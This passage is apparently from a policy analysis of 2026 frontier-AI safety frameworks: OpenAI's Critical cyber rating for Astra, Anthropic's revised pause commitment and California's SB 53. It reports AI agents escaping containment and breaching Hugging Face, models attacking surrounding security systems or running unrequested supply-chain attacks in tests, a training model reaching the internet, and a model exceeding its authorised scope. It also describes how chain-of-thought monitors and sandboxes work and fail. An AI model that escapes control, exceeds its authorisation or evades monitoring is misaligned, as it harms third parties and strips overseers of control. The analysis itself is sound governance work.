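OpenAI also stood to gain from the designation. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of models for defence against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. Being the first model to reach the Critical level is good advertising to those customers, provided that OpenAI can still sell the model. OpenAI therefore gave up less than it would have by rating a model Critical for biological weapons, though this does not weaken the evidence.

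### The safeguards OpenAI judged sufficient

OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover two routes to harm: people misusing Astra, and Astra taking unauthorised actions itself.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably and used classifiers and account monitoring to catch what the refusals missed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports, and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

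The restricted access is probably the strongest of these measures, because a criminal who never gets the advanced features cannot misuse them. The refusal rate is much harder to judge. OpenAI's framework requires the company to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, a level of performance the safeguard must reach. OpenAI did not give that level in its September announcement, so an outsider could not tell whether 91.5% cleared it comfortably or narrowly.

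OpenAI relied on better alignment and on monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, to guard against unauthorised actions. The monitoring can automatically stop work that looks unauthorised. OpenAI also recreated part of the Hugging Face episode to test whether models given very difficult hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

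The result is encouraging, but Astra's true rate of attempts may not be zero. If it had made none in 100 tests, for example, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. OpenAI also designed the trap around a failure it already knew about, and the earlier long-task model had shown that models can fail in ways nobody has thought to test.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, obtained a very different result when it gave a pre-release version of Astra tasks in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack that hit targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

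Astra appeared much safer than Sol in OpenAI's trap but less safe in the institute's simulation. One possible explanation is that the institute's figure counts completed attacks. Astra is the better hacker, so it would complete more attacks than Sol even if it started no more. This is only slightly reassuring, because completed attacks do the damage. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained away the specific behaviour in its trap without changing the general tendency behind it.

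The institute switched off classifiers that the released model has, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often customers' copies would attack someone. The result does show that OpenAI depended heavily on those classifiers. It became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. Until then, the public evidence for Astra's alignment came from OpenAI's own tests.

### Whether the trigger came before the harm

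OpenAI designated Astra as Critical before releasing it, and no catastrophe had happened. If the Critical level exists only to prevent severe harm, the designation came in time.

The Critical designation came too late for the smaller harm in OpenAI's second route, in which a model attacks someone without permission while still inside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and an unreleased model carried out the break-in nearly four weeks before OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra and about seven weeks before the designation.

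At the High level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment". It does not define that phrase, so a test with 1,200 agents may or may not count. At the Critical level, the framework would clearly have required safeguards during development. The trigger for these safeguards was therefore set one level too high.

Removing almost all of a model's refusals is the right way to measure its ability, but it means OpenAI runs the most dangerous version of the model when it knows least about what the model can do. The safeguards around a test should therefore match the highest level the model might have reached. In July, OpenAI instead relied on its estimate of the model's ability, which was too low.

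OpenAI says the safeguards it already used in its products would have prevented the break-in. If this is right, the company had the necessary technology but had not applied it to its own research. Business Today reports that OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

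The replay is weak evidence because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the monitoring system. A real incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training found a gap in the network controls and reached the live internet. The expanded monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, but the controls that should have prevented the access had failed again.

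### An old objection to the top level

The Federation of American Scientists had raised a similar problem in 2024. In OpenAI's first framework, a model could reach the Critical level for autonomy if it could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", that is, copy itself out of the company's control. OpenAI promised to use safeguards to reduce the risk from such a model to High. The Federation objected that the other safeguards are useless once a model can leave, and proposed that developers not train or even possess a model that comes close to this ability.

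OpenAI's second framework partly avoids the objection by dropping the threshold for self-replication. It moved self-replication to a list of research topics, which have no levels that trigger a halt. The cyber level also differs in principle, because it concerns what a model can do to hardened systems in general. A model could break into many browsers and still be unable to leave a computer with no network connection, so reaching the level does not mean every safeguard has failed.

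In practice, the objection is still strong. OpenAI contains its models with software, and a Critical model is by definition very good at finding flaws in software. The framework lists OpenAI's infrastructure among the systems that such a model might hack. It also warns that even at the High level, a model able to act alone for long periods and get past sandboxes (isolated test environments) or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to control all other risks. OpenAI wrote this 15 months before the July break-in, but reserved the strictest development safeguards for the Critical level.

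The objection also counts against the promised halt. Stopping further development prevents a more dangerous successor but leaves the existing model just as capable. OpenAI must still store that model securely and run it to test any new safeguard.

Taken literally, the Federation's remedy would ban possessing anything close to the Critical level. That would have ruled out Astra, and defenders would have lost a tool that was already finding flaws for software makers to fix. A less restrictive remedy would be to require the full development safeguards at High. The period of about seven months between OpenAI's first High cyber rating and its first Critical one would have been a good time to write the missing standard. OpenAI did strengthen its protections against misuse with each release in that period, but the break-in did not come from misuse.

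### Which pauses the framework required

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. Only some of these decisions have a clear basis in the framework.

| When | What OpenAI did | What prompted it | Basis in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Paused internal access to the long-task model | Misbehaviour in use | None specific |
| After the July break-in | Stopped some research models from running code or using internet tools; paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks | The break-in | None specific |
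| From 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Possible Critical level | Safeguards during development |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest reinforcement learning run | The break-in and the possible Critical level | Partly the same |
| September | Limited Astra's advanced cyber features | Critical designation | Safeguards before release, in a form that OpenAI chose |
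| After 20 September | Halted training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | None specific |
| September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Alignment tests | Safeguards before release, without a pass mark |

The September halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese-language account of OpenAI's later disclosures. Reuters reported in September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding the model was probably OpenAI's most expensive customer-facing precaution, because the company had already planned the release.

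The broadest interruptions therefore followed incidents. The written threshold mattered most in August, when the possible Critical rating gave OpenAI a reason to apply stricter security to all work on Astra. On 18 August, some training and evaluation was continuing because it met the new requirements, but a significant amount of other work was still paused.

OpenAI restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced the Critical designation. On a lenient reading of the framework, the run could continue because OpenAI had specified its new safeguards by then. On a strict reading, the halt should still have been in force because OpenAI had not published a Critical standard or updated the framework, as it had expected to do. The wording supports both readings, even though the whole Critical level depends on this clause.

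OpenAI used its discretion cautiously. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. A company that regarded its framework as a formality would probably not have accepted these burdens. But OpenAI also had strong outside reasons to pause, since the break-in was public and had harmed another company. It might use the same discretion less cautiously after a failure that nobody outside OpenAI had noticed.

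OpenAI has also admitted that its September pause hurt its competitive position. It cited this as a reason for common standards when it called for shared limits on all developers on 30 November, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. This is a fair argument for common rules, and also a warning about relying on one company to keep choosing such pauses.

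### Safety cases and reviews before release

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out guidelines meant to make such decisions more systematic. It proposes that structured safety documents "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that goal "aspirational" because it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

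The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the contents:

- Alignment: developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating in training, and track whether models can tell that someone is testing them. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, because a model might then learn to hide its intentions.
- Containment: developers should use versions of their latest models to attack their own sandboxes and find the gaps.
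- Monitoring: a live system should alert someone on call and pause a suspicious run automatically. Developers should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can later alter.

A safety case would combine these layers into one argument. Suppose a developer shows that an agent attempts something dangerous in 1 run in 100, that containment fails against 1 attempt in 100, and that monitoring misses 1 escape in 10. If the three failures are independent, 1 run in 100,000 ends in an undetected escape. Over 1,200 separate runs, the chance of at least one undetected escape is about 1.2%.

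The failures may not be independent, though. If an agent skilled enough to escape can always fool the monitor too, the figure rises to 1 run in 10,000, or about an 11% chance over 1,200 runs. In July, one mistake about the model's ability left it unmonitored and may also have led OpenAI to trust a container that was too weak. A good safety case would have to look for shared causes like this, and an outside reviewer would probably be better at finding them than the team that built the layers.

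The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) goes further and describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. It also says it has introduced safety cases, which it had called an aspiration seven weeks earlier.

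These reviews fix a weakness in the 2025 framework because they apply before employees use a model as well as before customers do. But the account does not state what result a model must achieve to pass. It is also vague about who checks the decisions, which "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group". The 2025 framework makes that group responsible for assessing the safeguards of every covered release. A blog post may be worded less carefully than a formal policy, but the word "may" would weaken this requirement if OpenAI carried it over into the framework.

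OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework, and in September that it was working on another to cover training. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published either. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October OpenAI did update its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

There is also some doubt about who carries out the existing framework. The first version relied on a dedicated preparedness team to run the tests. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

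OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its models and systems. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Published findings would make it harder for OpenAI to resume work with weak safeguards and call them sufficient. The findings would be more useful if the evaluators could compare those safeguards with a published standard for the Critical level. OpenAI has not yet provided one, although one of its models has already reached that level.

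## Anthropic's pause commitment and its revision, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's broadest pauses in 2026 followed incidents, and its framework did not clearly require most of those pauses. Anthropic had tried to decide in advance when it would pause. From September 2023, its policy committed it to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, the company replaced that commitment with one that depends on its competitors.

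### The pledge and its exceptions

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the sentence in 2024 and counted it among the "costly signals" that developers were serious. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes another line from the company showing that it intended the pause to be temporary.

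The 2023 policy also had an exception for extreme emergencies, and how narrowly it applied would depend on the judgement of whoever declared the emergency.

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), retained the promise in a more general form. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

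Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer could first approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures existed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers and offer a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the model's weights. It would also monitor the abilities of any new model during training. If they matched or exceeded those of the model it could not secure, Anthropic would "pause training" until it had "implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

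Only a failure to meet the security standard could require Anthropic to pause training. The company could keep training while its safeguards against misuse were unfinished, which makes sense because customers cannot misuse a model they cannot access. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the stronger restrictions.

In the same version, a footnote to the rule on who approves policy changes made an exception based on competitors' conduct. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The summary at the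 front of the policy stated the commitment without conditions.

### Version 3.0 makes delay depend on a lead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

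The company kept some firm promises of its own, including one to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help amateurs make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Its promise to pause changed much more, and an appendix now sets out when Anthropic will delay its work.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
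| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Protection at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Anything else | Nothing specific | No commitment |

The last row covers the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Version 2.2 required the company to pause unless it invoked an exception, so uncertainty about rivals left the duty to pause in place, whereas under version 3.0 it leaves Anthropic free to continue.

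The standard of evidence is also uneven. The first promise applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" of a lead, but it lapses as soon as the company stops believing in that lead. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and its safeguards need a year of work. If it delays for five months and then decides that its remaining three-month lead is no longer significant, it may end the delay with seven months of safety work unfinished.

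Both promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines by their ability to automate research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, but could not greatly accelerate research, would trigger neither promise.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, released in April, it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, because readers had found the earlier wording unclear. Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even where the appendix does not require it. This is reassuring about the company's intentions, but Anthropic could hardly break a promise only to consider pausing.

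Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective on 8 July, redefined the "highly capable" level. A model now reaches it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains the doubling. Anthropic explains that a steady overall pace would not count as doubling, even if research would have slowed sharply without AI. For example, if a chip shortage halved the pace and AI tools doubled it again, the second test would not be met, although half of the progress would depend on AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway improvement. This is a reasonable aim, but the definition also narrows the conditions under which Anthropic has promised to delay.

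### Roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic thinks the old policy worked best as a "forcing function", a public deadline that made different teams cooperate on safeguards. The work before the release of Claude Opus 4 supports this view. In Version 3.0, Anthropic tries to use two kinds of document to preserve the effect without the threat of a pause.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic grades its own progress. The company will "strive to avoid" weakening goals merely because it cannot meet them.

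Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the outside hackers in its reward programme combined. It gave itself until 1 January 2027 and expressed "moderate confidence". It then built an automated system, compared the results with those of reward programmes run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The goal was difficult and useful, and its test was fairly clear, although Anthropic judged the result itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap also plans a policy on the speed of AI development.

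A roadmap cannot replace a pause, however. If Anthropic had missed the jailbreak goal, it would have had to say so publicly, but it could still have released its next model on schedule.

Risk Reports appear every three to six months and must describe the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards, and the absolute level of risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it relies partly on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, it must describe those rivals and report what it has done to encourage regulation. This is much more than most developers publish, and it preserves some of the disclosure that the old footnote required.

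The reports only loosely bind Anthropic's future behaviour. The company promises to keep its safeguards in line with each report, or else to track noteworthy changes and disclose them, generally in a later report. If it removed a safeguard the week after publishing a report, the public might not find out for nearly six months.

### The cyber threshold that never arrived

Version 2.2 set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research. It listed cyber operations separately, among abilities that could pose serious risks but whose thresholds and safeguards were "not clear at present".

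Anthropic listed fairly specific concerns, namely that a model could find new chains of zero-day exploits, write complex malware, or run large intrusions that are hard to detect. It promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and consider restricting access to the most capable ones. It hoped to publish updates about every six months and intended to set the threshold in a future version. It had a sensible reason for waiting: the same abilities help defenders, and strict safeguards might prove unnecessary.

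The policy required Anthropic to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. This deadline never applied to cyber operations, because the policy set no threshold for them.

An older rule might have added some pressure. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It dropped that rule in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. The objection is fair, but the company did not set another deadline in its place.

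Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 has an entry for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic removed the category without resolving the question it had deferred. The company still tests for hacking ability, but no result obliges it to add safeguards.

A developer can defer a threshold more safely by specifying a default that applies until the threshold is set. Anthropic could have written that its ASL-3 safeguards would apply to any model that completed a simulated network attack, unless it had published a better threshold by then. Delay would then have had consequences for the company. Without a default, leaving the threshold blank was the easiest option at every stage, however good the original intentions were.

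### Why one developer's promise is weak

A simple game shows the pressure on a developer that has promised to pause. The developer and a rival must each decide whether to pause for safety work or continue. The first number in each cell is the developer's payoff, and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

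Both would prefer a joint pause to a race, since 3 is better than 2. But if the rival pauses, our developer gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, our developer gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Our developer does better by continuing in either case, and the same is true of the rival, so they race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the developer has promised to pause, and breaking the promise lowers its payoff by c through lost trust, staff or customers. Its payoff from continuing is then 4 − c if the rival pauses and 2 − c if the rival continues.

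- If c is below 1, the promise changes nothing.
- If c is between 1 and 2, the developer will pause only if it expects the rival to pause too.
- If c is above 2, it will pause whatever the rival does.

In the middle case, where both developers face a cost of 1.5, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each developer believes about the other. A conditional promise, such as Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, can help because it makes pausing less risky for the rival. Such a promise works only if each developer can check what the other is doing.

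If only our developer faces a cost above 2, it pauses alone and gets 0, while its rival gets 4. A strong promise by one company therefore puts that company at a disadvantage, which is a large part of Anthropic's argument for the change.

The penalty for revising a promise also matters, because a company can rewrite its policy before breaking it. If the penalty would be 3 for breaking the promise but only 0.5 for revising it, the promise has a binding force of 0.5. Anthropic's revision drew criticism, but the company did not have to breach its policy to escape the pledge.

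The game is too pessimistic in one respect, because real developers face the decision repeatedly. If each would respond to a breach by racing from then on, a developer that breaks a joint pause gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. It therefore does better by keeping to the pause if it expects more than one further round. This reasoning fails if a single round could decide the race permanently, and many people at these companies fear that automated AI research could make that happen.

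### Three competitor clauses

Anthropic's old footnote, OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's framework all allow for what rivals do, but they ask for different things in return.

OpenAI's clause has the clearest trigger, a rival's release of a dangerous system, and it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than that rival. Anthropic's footnote could apply earlier, when a rival was about to cross a threshold, and it didn't require Anthropic to remain more protective than the rival. But it did require Anthropic to admit that its own systems added to the danger and to lobby for regulation, which OpenAI's clause does not require.

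Google DeepMind's provision is the least definite. According to its framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, its measures will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The company may also weigh how much risk it adds relative to competitors. Because the provision describes a consideration rather than an event, an outsider could hardly tell when it had changed a decision.

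All three require less of a developer than the clause METR proposed in 2023, but they are still exceptions to a rule. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy goes further because it makes competitors' behaviour part of the rule itself. The company no longer has to invoke a clause to continue, and someone who wants it to delay must show that one of the two conditions for delay applies.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

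Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do collectively. If it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

A lone pause makes the world less safe only if the remaining developer becomes dangerous enough to outweigh the risk the pause removes. Suppose a careful company adds 1 unit of risk and a careless one adds 5. If the careful company pauses, the total falls from 6 to 5. It rises above 6 only if the careless company becomes more than 20% more dangerous once it leads. If the two companies were equally careful, the remaining one would have to become more than twice as dangerous for the total to rise. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for a developer that is much safer than its rivals, which developers would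 like to believe about themselves. Anthropic does not estimate how much safer it is than its rivals or how much more dangerous they would become if it paused.

The claim about lost influence is also weaker than it first appears. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he accepts in a footnote that a company can still pull others towards better practices when it is not in the lead, though less powerfully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this concession undermines the case for racing to stay in front. A company that pauses also keeps its existing models, researchers and revenue. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic voluntarily delayed training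 its next model by six weeks in November 2026. Short delays therefore seem manageable, but a pause of a year or more would be much harder.

Version 2.2 already covered the situation Anthropic feared, because the footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a reckless rival was about to cross a threshold. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the exception when needed, though it would have had to explain itself publicly. The revision mainly helps when the evidence about rivals is unclear, which is also when a company considering a launch can most easily persuade itself that lower safeguards are justified.

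A second argument is better. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company may describe a danger more honestly if admitting it doesn't mean stopping work, but then the admission doesn't oblige the company to do anything. Having outsiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold would deal with the same incentive without removing the requirement for safeguards or a pause.

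### Whether the pledge gave way as it began to bind

Critics suspect that Anthropic kept the pledge only while it was easy to keep. The company writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". If that is right, no pause was due when Anthropic revised the pledge.

But the pledge was becoming harder to keep. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under version 2.2, a model counted as having crossed the threshold unless Anthropic could rule that out.

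Crossing that first threshold would probably not have stopped training. It required the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic said it already met, and a written case that the model's own aims did not make it dangerous. The company had begun writing such reports anyway. The next threshold was the real obstacle, because it required protection against theft by states, under an ASL-4 standard that Anthropic had not finished writing.

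Version 3.0 moves this level of security into the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on how to achieve it. The company seems to have realized that its commitment might soon require a safeguard it did not know how to build, and to have changed the commitment before that happened. The critics are therefore right that there was pressure to loosen the commitment, though the public record does not show that a pause was imminent.

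They are also right that the change was large. Holden Karnofsky, who led the new version's development and had written in favour of if-then commitments in 2024, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he accepted that people could easily have read the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that if the promise had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so directly. The reply is persuasive, because the warning was in a footnote while the summary described a public commitment with no such condition.

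### What people inside the company can stop

Anthropic's policy relies on several internal arrangements to make its promises hold. Each has some power and an important limit.

| Arrangement | What it can do | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible scaling officer | Approve or refuse development and release decisions | Also interprets the policy and helps propose changes to it |
| Board of directors | Refuse a change to the policy | Can approve a weaker policy as easily as a stronger one |
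| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers | Anthropic need only consult it about changes to the policy |
| Published changes | Let outsiders compare versions and criticise the reasons | Notice can come on the day a change takes effect |
| Staff reporting channel | Start an investigation and bring serious breaches to the board | Covers only breaches of the current policy |

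The trust and the board must also both approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose. This is a real check on the argument that a company under pressure is most likely to use. However, the approval may not have to come before a launch, because risk reports follow a calendar rather than the release schedule.

Some of these arrangements grew stronger in 2026. The trust gained its powers over outside reviews in April. Staff can now report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the responsible scaling officer, and the board receives a quarterly summary of these reports. Since July, Anthropic has had to show each unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, which makes a misleading public version riskier to publish. Earlier in the year, however, the rule covered all staff with ordinary clearance.

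Other commitments became weaker. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish changes to the policy before they took effect, while version 3.0 allows it to publish them the day they take effect. Version 2.2 also called for Anthropic to rehearse for emergencies, including a pause in training, and to notify the US government when a model needed more than the basic safeguards. The governance commitments in version 3.0 include neither. A company that never rehearses a pause will find it harder to carry one out, even if it wants to.

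The best evidence of how these checks work is Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, in which it reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguous rule may have required an update. It had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the promised safety buffer.

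Anthropic judged that none of these lapses created much risk, which seems fair, and few companies would have disclosed them voluntarily. But the review found them only after they had happened. In three of the four cases, Anthropic's response included changing or clarifying the rule. One of the two general lessons it drew was that the policy needed more flexibility.

Publication has had at least one visible effect. Readers' complaints about version 3.0 led Anthropic, five weeks later, to clarify its position on pausing. The checks may also have had effects that outsiders cannot see, since an internal objection could delay a launch without leaving a public trace, but they did not preserve the pledge. If Anthropic followed its own procedure, the board approved version 3.0 after consulting the trust, so an employee who objected had no breach to report.

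The pledge would have been harder to withdraw if Anthropic had needed the trust's consent to weaken the policy, or had been required to give six months' notice. A long notice period would still let the company correct a bad rule, but would prevent it from rewriting a rule to suit the next launch. By its own reasoning, Anthropic has little incentive to accept such a restriction alone, because its rivals could still change their policies without notice.

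## California's SB 53: a law that enforces a developer's own framework

Companies may accept a restriction that none of them would adopt alone if a legislature imposes it on all of them. California took this approach in September 2025, when it enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks, but they still write those frameworks and can change them.

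### What the statute requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, must have a framework. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could therefore train the most capable model without having to write one.

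The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

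SB 53's main requirement, in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for model weights, and risks from using models inside the company. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The statute sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or the safeguards, and no official has to approve them.

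| Subject | What a large developer must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the framework | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | The change may weaken the framework |
| New models | Publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the release date | It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details |
| Internal use | Send the state a summary of its risk assessments every three months | The summaries are confidential, and the developer may choose another reasonable schedule |
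| Critical safety incidents | Report them within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The definition is narrow |
| Public statements | Avoid materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or its compliance | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| Staff who report dangers or breaches | Not retaliate, and provide an anonymous internal channel | The protection covers only staff responsible for the risk of critical incidents |

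Under the 30-day rule, a developer could change its framework on Monday, release a model under the new rules on Tuesday, and publish the change four weeks later. A prosecutor could argue that the published text remains binding until the developer publishes the new version, but the statute is unclear on this point.

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. Employees can sue over retaliation, and the law makes these cases easier to win. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

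### The incident that the reporting rule missed

OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the July 2026 incident in which agents it was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

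The exclusion may be slightly narrower than that. The statute also counts it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, which is not quite the same as deception. But the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this had materially increased catastrophic risk, so the reporting duty would be hard to enforce.

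A developer could have a duty to follow its framework even where it has no duty to report, because the framework must cover internal use. In this case, though, a prosecutor would first have to persuade a court that the test was a "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's promise depends on that phrase, which is undefined.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now regards the narrower approach as a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that the earlier bill could have started work on mandatory audits. Audits might have found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, but this is speculation, since much would have depended on what the auditors examined.

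OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for behavior that could breach another company's security. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and cites an expert who thinks the request could also help OpenAI by hindering competitors. The proposal would still close a gap, because California now has to rely on each developer to promise such monitoring.

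### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

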